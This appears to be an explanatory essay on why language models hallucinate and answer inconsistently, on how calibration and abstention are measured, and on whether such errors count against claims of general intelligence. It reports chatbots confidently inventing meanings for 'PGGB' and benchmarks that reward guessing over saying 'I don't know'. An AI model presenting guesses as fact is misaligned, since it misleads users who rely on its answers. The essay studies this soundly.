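# Hallucination, Inconsistency and General Intelligence, and How Language Models' Knowledge of Their Own Limits Is Measured

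## What hallucination, inconsistency and general intelligence mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer almost any question fluently, but some of their answers are false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots said that it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from, as a reliable human assistant would.

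Researchers call such answers hallucinations. Critics take them as a sign that these systems lack something essential to general intelligence, while defenders reply that people misremember and bluff too. Much of the disagreement is about what the words mean and how the systems work.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model generates text one token at a time. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

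If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that only three tokens were in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the leader's share rises to 87 per cent. At zero the decoder simply takes the token with the highest score. At any higher setting the choice is a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

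The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The model can learn from its training text what a date looks like and where it belongs in a sentence, which lets it produce a plausible birthday but not determine the correct one.

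In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, and they often try to reduce hallucination too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training techniques, but these have not eliminated hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to choose between models, because most of these tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

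Random sampling explains much of why a model can give different answers to the same question. In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. If the model had placed nearly all its probability on one date, the three answers would almost certainly have matched, so the variation suggests that it had spread its probability over many dates.

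Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove this variation. Computers round when they add, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change with the other requests a server processes in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then continues from a different text. Hydari and Iqbal add causes that a user cannot see, such as a new model version or a different set of retrieved documents. Because of these causes, and because operators add some randomness on purpose, disagreement between two runs is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Contradictory answers to logically linked questions are harder to attribute to such causes.

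### The terms

A **hallucination** is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy." This definition excludes answers that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be a company." Many researchers do not make this distinction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, 23 of whom thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so. A published hallucination figure may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

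**Inconsistency** means giving answers that cannot all be true when a question is repeated or reworded, or when several questions are logically linked. The three birthdays are one example. A model would also be inconsistent if it said that Madrid is south of Paris in one answer and that Paris is south of Madrid in the next. At least one of the inconsistent answers must be false, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong date every time.

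Hallucination and inconsistency overlap a good deal. Kim and colleagues took factual questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again with different wording and settings but no added hints. With ten variants per question, at least one attempt produced the correct answer for 62 per cent of the errors, so most of these hallucinations were also inconsistencies. Another 36 per cent stayed wrong and confident throughout, but that share fell to 4 per cent when the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty. Lucky guesses may inflate the 62 per cent, since a single correct answer was enough to count, and larger models may behave differently.

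**Confidence** is the probability a model gives, in words or in its internal numbers, that its answer is correct. **Calibration** is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster could meet that standard by announcing 30 per cent every morning, but the forecasts wouldn't show which days were more likely to be wet. That forecaster has no **discrimination**, which for a language model is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

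**Abstention** means declining to answer because of uncertainty, such as by saying "I don't know what PGGB stands for." Refusing to explain how to build a weapon is not abstention, because the reason is policy. The **correctness threshold** is the probability of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. It depends on the scoring. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a blank scores zero, the threshold is 50 per cent.

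A model's **error rate** is its wrong answers as a share of all questions. Some benchmarks publish a **hallucination rate**, which is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on. If a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30, its error rate is 10 per cent and its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. OpenAI, however, uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate.

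**Self-knowledge** is information a system has about its own abilities and limits, beyond what an outsider could infer from the question alone. Anyone can predict that a chatbot will do badly on the birthdays of obscure people, so a model that abstains on all such questions shows very little self-knowledge. **Metacognition** is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to decide what to do. A student does this when she notices that her answer is a guess and skips the question.

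### Lies, copied errors and misread documents

A liar makes a statement they believe is false in order to deceive. Hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intent. This is also true of errors that a rewording corrects, even though the right answer was within the model's reach. Kim and colleagues compare these errors to a familiar human slip, which nobody would call a lie. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark.

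A model can also repeat a mistake from its training text, such as a popular misconception. A reader may be unable to tell this from hallucination, but the cause is different. Cleaner training text would prevent these repeated mistakes but not hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, pretraining leads to false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. The birthday example also suggests that hallucination is more than copying errors, since its three different dates are unlikely to have all come from one mistaken source.

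Misreading a supplied document is the older meaning of the word. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give as the standard definition text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. A program that summarises a company's accounts and gets the profit wrong commits this error. Faithfulness and truth can diverge, because an accurate summary of false accounts is faithful and false. In the 2025 paper Kalai and colleagues use the name "intrinsic" hallucination for answers that contradict the user's own prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. (There is one. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward.)

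Critics object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, which suggests that a language model perceives things. Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue for "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, because it does not imply that models have senses or bad intentions. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers "shameless guesses" because, as *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards correct answers and does not penalise incorrect ones. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that pretraining does carry a penalty, which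 is larger the less probability the model gave to the actual next token.

### General intelligence

By a common informal definition, a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. A machine that has it is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from this definition and conclude that current language models qualify. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they look for breadth, meaning abilities across many domains, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection, since no human is perfect. They answer the objection from hallucination with a form of the **parity argument**, which holds that a flaw found in generally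 intelligent humans cannot disqualify a machine.

Philosophers disagree about what else general intelligence requires. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin rejected the definition, arguing that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce all the right outputs, yet no one would think it intelligent. Will Conner found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them. Another commenter argued that a philosophy professor can report more or less where her answers are likely to be weak, while a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. Experiments can test this last claim, which concerns self-knowledge.

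### Three senses of "separable"

People who say that reliability is separable from general intelligence may be answering any of three questions, and evidence about one is often used to argue about another.

Deciding whether reliability is part of what general intelligence means requires an argument about what the concept is for and which cases it should cover. Test scores cannot settle it. If reliability is not part of the meaning, an error-prone machine can count as generally intelligent, just as error-prone people do.

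*Can a system be general without making errors, even in principle?* The evidence consists of proofs, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is compatible with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which applies to models after pretraining and before any further training.

Whether more capable models are also more reliable has to be measured. On one test of factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but more than three times as many wrong ones, because GPT-5-mini abstained far more often. Knowing more can also make it harder for a model to judge its limits. In an example from OpenAI, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its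 answer.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If general intelligence required freedom from error, and every general system had to err, then nothing could be generally intelligent, including humans. A proof that error is unavoidable would therefore be at least as much a reason to reject that strict definition as to deny that machines are generally intelligent. If each new model turned out more reliable than the last, that would reflect how companies build models and would not change what "general intelligence" means. The following sections cover the meaning of general intelligence and the comparison with human error, then the proofs, then the measurements.

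## The argument that error does not rule out general intelligence

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* on 2 February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence, and they answered a list of objections, including hallucination. Their positive case, as Johnson sets it out, uses three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier consists of gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of early 2026 had met the lower two tiers.

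They reply that hallucination is becoming less prevalent, but that "it does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", since humans too are "prone to false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions" and often state them with confidence. The philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes this reply in the Daily Nous discussion. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities are broad and deep enough, and clear cases show roughly how much is enough.
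2. Individual humans are clear cases.
3. Humans hold false memories and biases, and often assert them with confidence.
4. So confident error is compatible with general intelligence.
5. A machine should not have to meet a stricter standard than a human.
6. Hallucination is confident error.
7. So hallucination does not disqualify a machine.

The argument does not depend on the remark that hallucination is becoming less prevalent. If sound, it would hold even if the problem were getting worse. It removes an objection but gives no positive reason to call anything intelligent, since a program that prints random words also makes errors.

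### The premises about intelligence and humans

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the definition explains intelligence by "cognitive" abilities without explaining "cognitive", which risks circularity. Feser (2026) also argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence and is not what intelligence consists of. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. But people who can do all that still make mistakes, and Feser allows that immaturity or brain damage can block the abilities that normally result from intelligence. The parity argument therefore survives the change of definition, although Feser denies that machines have any intelligence at all.

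Kenny Easwaran, on Daily Nous, questions whether humans are a clear case of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues state this as an assumption, and set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans. Easwaran suspects that talk of "general" intelligence borrows illegitimately from Alan Turing's idea of a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Humans are not universal in that way. If that means they lack general intelligence, the parity argument can no longer use them as its example. But the objection from hallucination would also fail, because lacking general intelligence would not distinguish models from people.

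Hardly anyone denies that humans sometimes make confident errors. The serious objections are about whether hallucinations resemble those errors and whether both should be judged by the same standard.

### Errors from a different process

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, thinks the resemblance between human and model errors is superficial. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that people say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. A language model has no motive to lie and takes no drugs. It produces all its statements, true and false, by the same process of reconstructing which words are likely in a context, and Marcus expects that process to produce some errors even with perfect data.

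The list of human causes includes misremembering and failing to think something through. Neither needs a motive, and these are the errors that the parity argument relies on. Having a common source for truths and falsehoods doesn't obviously separate machines from people either. Someone who confidently gives the wrong year for a cousin's wedding is using the same memory that supplies the right year for her own. Chen and colleagues answer more generally, in a passage that Feser quotes, that generally intelligent systems "need not replicate human cognitive architecture". A different process counts against a system only if it lacks something that general intelligence requires.

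Marcus does propose some missing parts. He says models cannot tell truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work. These claims about what models can do would matter a great deal if they were true of every model, but they fit a model that answers in a single pass much better than one that works through a problem first. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one contributor describes models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. These models write out intermediate steps and return to an earlier point when a strategy fails or a step looks wrong. The contributor doubts that the written steps faithfully report the underlying computation, but the steps clearly improve the results. How well models check their own work therefore has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from a difference in process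 alone.

Marcus also argues that the goal of AGI should not be to recreate humans, because nobody wants a machine that lies or has psychiatric disorders. This is sensible advice about what to build, but it does not bear on whether an existing machine counts as AGI. Engineers can likewise aim for a car that never breaks down and still count today's cars as cars.

### Behaviour as evidence when engineers built the imitation

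Tim Maudlin's look-up table, described earlier, shows that good outputs do not logically guarantee intelligence. Maudlin's second argument on Daily Nous concerns evidence. We understand intelligence first from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. Knowing that a speaker is human is part of that reason. Maudlin compares this to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be if many people had been working hard to make things that look like apples. Maudlin says that using this background knowledge is ordinary good reasoning, and that Chen and colleagues are wrong to call it bias.

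In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes the related complaint that developers have designed systems to show the outward signs of thought. Salvaggio argues that it is therefore circular to use the same tests to build a system and then to evaluate it.

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. This does not answer Maudlin, who agrees about people and is asking about things engineered to resemble them. A better answer is that we should discount some kinds of behaviour more than others. Training on human text explains fluent prose well, so fluent prose is weak evidence of intelligence. It explains a correct proof for a new olympiad problem less well, because resembling a proof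 is not enough to make it correct. Similarly, an apple that tastes right and whose seeds grow into apple trees has passed tests that a lifelike fake would fail.

A commenter asked whether good enough output could ever persuade Maudlin on its own. Maudlin said no, because of the look-up table, and added that it makes no difference if the table would be larger than the visible universe. That's correct for a definition. But Maudlin describes our judgements about other minds as inferences to the best explanation, and size matters there because nobody will ever encounter such a table.

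Hallucinations are some evidence for the imitation account, even if they don't rule out general intelligence. A system that only imitated would likely produce plausible falsehoods wherever plausible text is easy to write and the truth is hard to get, as with the chatbots' meanings for "PGGB". But the evidence is not strong, because a system that understood a good deal would also make such errors if its developers rewarded guessing.

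Feser thinks the design of computers shows that they only simulate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians. We know that magicians use sleight of hand, so however good the show is, we know it is not real magic. If he is right, hallucination is irrelevant to whether computers are intelligent, because a computer that never erred would still only be simulating intelligence.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci published a further reply, *AI and the human mind*, in *Nature* on 9 April (Vannacci, 2026). He argues that Chen and colleagues treat humans and models as two black boxes to judge by their outputs, but that only the human mind is one. He says we have no other explanation of human cognitive behaviour, whereas the known mechanism of next-token prediction already explains what models do. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism alone cannot fully account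 for a system's behaviour. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, his longer Italian version of the argument, adds that a model's enormous complexity does not make it mysterious in principle.

Someone who knows that training rewarded good predictions knows what developers selected the system for, but not what procedures it acquired in order to predict well. The training objective therefore only partly explains the system's behaviour. Bergen, one of the four authors, admits in an interview with Johnson that researchers do not understand why their efforts to build such capable systems succeeded. Vannacci's test would also imply that humans had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, a conclusion few would accept. Vannacci could answer that humans still count as intelligent because we drew the concept of intelligence from them. But that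 answer relies on the origin of the concept rather than on whether a mechanical explanation is available.

### Knowing where one's knowledge is thin

The Daily Nous commenter who compared models with a philosophy professor accepted that humans misremember and make things up, but bet that the professor's own account of her weak spots would correlate with how often, and how badly, she went wrong. If people can roughly predict where they will go wrong and models cannot, the parity argument misses the important difference between them by comparing only their errors.

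Chen and colleagues could reply that general intelligence does not require such a map, just as they say it does not require a body or independent goals. But another commenter, Daniel Story, argued that they use the human standard inconsistently. They define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. The same worry arises here if they excuse a machine's weaknesses because humans share them, but treat the human strengths it lacks as inessential. A defender of parity needs an independent reason for not requiring self-knowledge.

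Brian Leiter, who hosted the discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports, argued that models decide legal cases like law students because judges leave some of their real reasons out of their written opinions, and models learn only from what is written. A reader answered that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The answer is fair, but it does not cover hallucination. Not having read about PGGB explains why a chatbot does not know what the letters mean, but not why it gives a meaning anyway.

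The better answer to the professor comparison is that models' errors are not "completely unpredictable". Kim and colleagues found that inviting two small models to express uncertainty sharply reduced their persistent confident errors. This result only hints at predictability, since a model that hedged on every question would show the same drop. The answer depends on whether models are less confident when they are wrong than when they are right, which researchers can measure.

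David Duffy offered a different defence on Daily Nous, comparing models to patients with neurological deficits, including people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory problems, and people who are blind without realising it. Duffy does not think that such deficits take away general intelligence. These cases show that someone can be confidently wrong about her own abilities and still be intelligent. But a patient who does not know that she is blind may still know that she speaks no Finnish, so we can infer little from her case about a system that had no sense of its limits in any subject.

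### Reliability in the original idea of AGI

Marcus returned to the subject in a short reply in *Nature*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on benchmarks does not establish such competence. They argue that current systems lack, among other things, reliability under uncertainty and resistance to systematic failure.

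Their historical argument is weaker than it looks. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, describes the ideal system in that work as the one that does best on average over problems drawn from a particular probability distribution. A system can do well on average and still fail sometimes, so on such a definition reliability raises its score, but no fixed amount is required. They also cite a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes reliability more directly. But even if the first users of "AGI" did require reliability, that would settle only what they meant by the term. A blog post on the exchange, *Turing cycles*, observes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind C-3PO and Commander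 Data. Chen and colleagues could avoid the historical objection by dropping the term "AGI".

According to Johnson, they think industry leaders judge AI by what would be profitable and so demand perfect reliability, which nobody demands of an individual human. An earlier essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, separates reliability from generality by comparing today's models to ENIAC, a computer of 1945. ENIAC was far less reliable than modern machines, but it was general-purpose because its programmers could use loops and conditional instructions. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but ENIAC's generality followed from its set of instructions, which an engineer could inspect, and nobody has a similar list for intelligence. Also, if ENIAC had failed at every second step, it would have been general-purpose only in theory.

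Quattrociocchi and colleagues are not asking for perfection. Their best evidence is a 2025 experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or thin, the people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material. Pointing out that humans also make errors does not answer this evidence, because humans did the same task and behaved differently. However, the experiment covered only one task and used models from 2025 or earlier, so it cannot show that the gap is permanent or that it extends to other subjects.

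### How much error, and in what pattern

The parity argument establishes that error is compatible with general intelligence, but not that every amount and pattern of error is. Similarly, a person can have an accident and still be a good driver, but not if they have one every day. The argument relies on the example of humans, who are generally intelligent and whose errors fall within one range. That example cannot show that general intelligence is compatible with errors outside that range.

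Chen and colleagues' definition limits how much error is compatible with general intelligence, because it requires depth, meaning strong performance, and enough errors make performance weak. Small differences in error rate can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose that a task has twenty steps, that one uncorrected mistake ruins it and that mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about 82 per cent of these tasks, while one that does so 95 per cent of the time will complete only about 36 per cent. If the second system could catch and fix half of its mistakes, it would complete about 60 per cent. A system's ability to notice its errors therefore affects how much it can do, even if the definition of "intelligence" does not include self-knowledge.

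Defending the stronger claim for an actual model would require comparing it with people on the same questions, with both equally free to say "I don't know". If the model's confident errors were no more frequent, serious or hard to detect than those of some people who clearly count as generally intelligent, then by parity they would not rule out general intelligence in the model. If they were worse, defenders of the claim would have to show that the model still had enough depth in enough domains. That would require a threshold for "enough", and Chen and colleagues hold that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". Clear cases such as Einstein and a pocket calculator give little help in classifying a system that wins olympiad medals but also makes up abbreviations.

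It also isn't obvious which humans models should be compared with. A contributor to Leiter Reports objected that models have vast memory, data and energy, and that a person with the same resources would do at least as well, which suggests that ordinary human performance is too low a bar. Chen and colleagues reject a similar complaint about how much data models need, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. That argument works for skills, but conditions still matter for errors, since a scholar in a library will give fewer false references than the same scholar working from memory.

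The pattern of errors also affects how far one can generalize from a model's successes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while in AI it does not. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with a rewording that any human would find equivalent. An examiner who sees a student solve three hard mechanics problems can reasonably assume that she can solve the easy ones. The examiner would have to test a model on the easy ones too, so the same successes support a narrower conclusion about what the model can do.

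### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that we should expect machines to have uneven abilities. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call intelligence like ours "familiar". A system with "strange" intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways, sometimes within a single domain, and makes errors that few humans would.

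Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier then mislabels it. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers making these mistakes were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, whereas critics had taken the mistakes as proof that classifiers had learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which would look ridiculous to a creature that did not experience them, but which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. This version of the parity argument does not require machine errors to resemble human ones. Marcus's point about different processes therefore does not count against it, since a different process should fail in different places.

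However, it makes a yes-or-no verdict much harder to give, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. Suppose one system scores 90 on mathematical problems and 40 on knowing when to withhold judgement, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights they tie at 65. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent of the total, the first leads by 75 to 63, and if judgement counts for 70 per cent, the second leads by 67 to 55. Some comparisons remain easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure. But when each system is well ahead on some tasks, we can't say which is more intelligent until someone specifies the purpose. Easwaran similarly suggests on Daily Nous that humans and some artificial systems simply have different ranges of generality.

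This weakens confident denials as much as the claim in Chen and colleagues' title that "the evidence is clear". Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that sceptics cannot infer a lack of general intelligence from a bizarre failure on a small range of tasks, and that enthusiasts cannot infer broad, humanlike abilities from a high IQ score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel excuse only isolated failures, though. A model that invented facts in most subjects would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments, so by their definition its intelligence would be less general.

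## Definitions of general intelligence that require reliability or self-monitoring

Chen and colleagues leave reliability out of their definition of general intelligence, but other researchers include it or require a system to monitor its own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes a 2007 book that described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". It also quotes Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997. His definition mentions complexity, speed and general knowledge but neither reliability nor self-understanding, so early definitions of AGI can support either view.

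### Four points out of a hundred

The 2025 definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus. The paper defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of human ability tests and which most modern IQ tests follow. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent signifies AGI. Three of the abilities concern memory: working memory, storing new long-term memories and retrieving old ones. The others are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed.

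Six of retrieval's ten points are for fluency, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, and the other four are for not hallucinating. To test for hallucination, the evaluator switches off web search and other tools, then asks factual questions. Some rest on a false premise, such as what key strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the four points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

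The description of this test does not specify which hallucination rate it means, and the choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and 4 wrongly, and abstains on the other 36. Its wrong answers are 4 per cent of all questions, which passes the 5 per cent cutoff, but 10 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, which fails. The cutoff also lacks a human comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues label their cutoffs for speech recognition and for reasoning about other people's beliefs "human-level", but not this one. Failing this test therefore does not show that a model is less reliable than a well-educated adult.

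GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57. Both earned four of the six points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucination. Hallucination therefore accounts for only 4 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, while its inability to store new long-term memories accounts for 10. On a strict reading, only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, so a system that hallucinated would not qualify, because it could reach at most 96. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested dimension. Many well-educated adults, whom the definition takes as its standard, would presumably fall short of that too.

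By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a later model to the definition's website, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on the GPT-5 figure. That figure is for a 2025 model and is a poor guide to its successors.

### Whether fluency can make up for hallucination

Adding up points lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this compensability. He rejects it, arguing that a generally intelligent system must be adequate in every essential ability. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning on long-term memory, and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole.

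GPT-5's retrieval score shows how much is at stake. Four points out of six for fluency is 67 per cent, and none out of four for avoiding hallucination is 0. Fluency carries 60 per cent of the weight, so the weighted arithmetic mean, the ordinary kind of average, is

$$0.6 \times 67 + 0.4 \times 0 \approx 40$$

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

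$$67^{0.6} \times 0^{0.4} = 0$$

Fourati replaces the zero with a floor of 0.0001 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.3. A floor of 1 per cent would have given about 12, so the exact score means little, but it drops sharply with either floor.

Someone who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that a point is worth the same wherever a system gains it. Ten more points of fluency add six to the retrieval score, however often the model hallucinates. Someone who uses the geometric mean assumes that each ability multiplies the value of the others, so fluency is worth almost nothing to a system with no precision. Doubling a score from 10 to 20 then helps as much as doubling one from 40 to 80.

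Which assumption is right depends on what the memory is for. A fluent assistant is useful to someone brainstorming uses for a pencil, even if a few of its suggestions are silly. A lawyer who needs precedents is worse off with a fluent but imprecise assistant than with none, because its fluency produces more invented cases to weed out.

The geometric mean also gives absurd results for some people. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, so without a floor on scores, the geometric mean would put her general intelligence at zero, however well she reasoned. A zero in one ability therefore cannot always be disqualifying, and a defender of the strict rule needs to explain why avoiding hallucination is essential when sight is not. One possible explanation is that unreliable memory makes every task that draws on it unreliable, whereas blindness doesn't make a mathematician's proofs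 any worse. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how abilities depend on each other, which an averaging formula cannot establish.

GPT-5's zero is a crude measurement because Hendrycks and colleagues set a single cutoff and mention no partial credit. A model with a hallucination rate of 6 per cent gets the same zero as one with a rate of 60 per cent. Either model would lose four points in an ordinary average, but the geometric mean treats both as lacking the ability completely.

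For the overall score, Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness $p$. If the ten abilities have scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$, the average is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalised mean with exponent $p$ is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$ and becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. As $p$ falls further, weak abilities lower the score more, until only the weakest counts. GPT-5 gets 58 at $p = 1$ (Fourati's inputs differ slightly from the published ones), 16 at $p = 0$ and 0 at $p = -1$. Averaging over the range from $-1$ to 1 gives 24. Fourati supports this figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, so the closeness of the numbers is weak evidence.

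Hallucination has surprisingly little effect on these stricter totals. Fourati uses a retrieval score of 40 for GPT-5, in which fluency has already offset hallucination. The zero for memory storage pulls the total down instead. If Hendrycks and colleagues had listed avoiding hallucination as a separate ability, it would have pulled the total down too. The result under a strict rule therefore depends partly on how finely the definition divides abilities.

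Some definitions don't let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), an agent reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests.

Reweighting can have the opposite effect. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give too much credit to a quick system that cannot retain anything. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by how central it is, judged partly by how closely it tracks overall intelligence in people. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14 per cent, speed 6, and memory storage and retrieval 7 each. Applied to GPT-5's published profile, however, those weights raise the total from 57 to about 64, because they also count its two memory problems less. Reynolds's other proposal, a separate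 index of whether a system makes fewer mistakes when it has repeated chances to correct itself, does more to address reliability. Reynolds regards error correction as one of the mechanisms that hold a set of abilities together under stress, and so part of what makes the set an intelligence.

### Metacognition as a requirement

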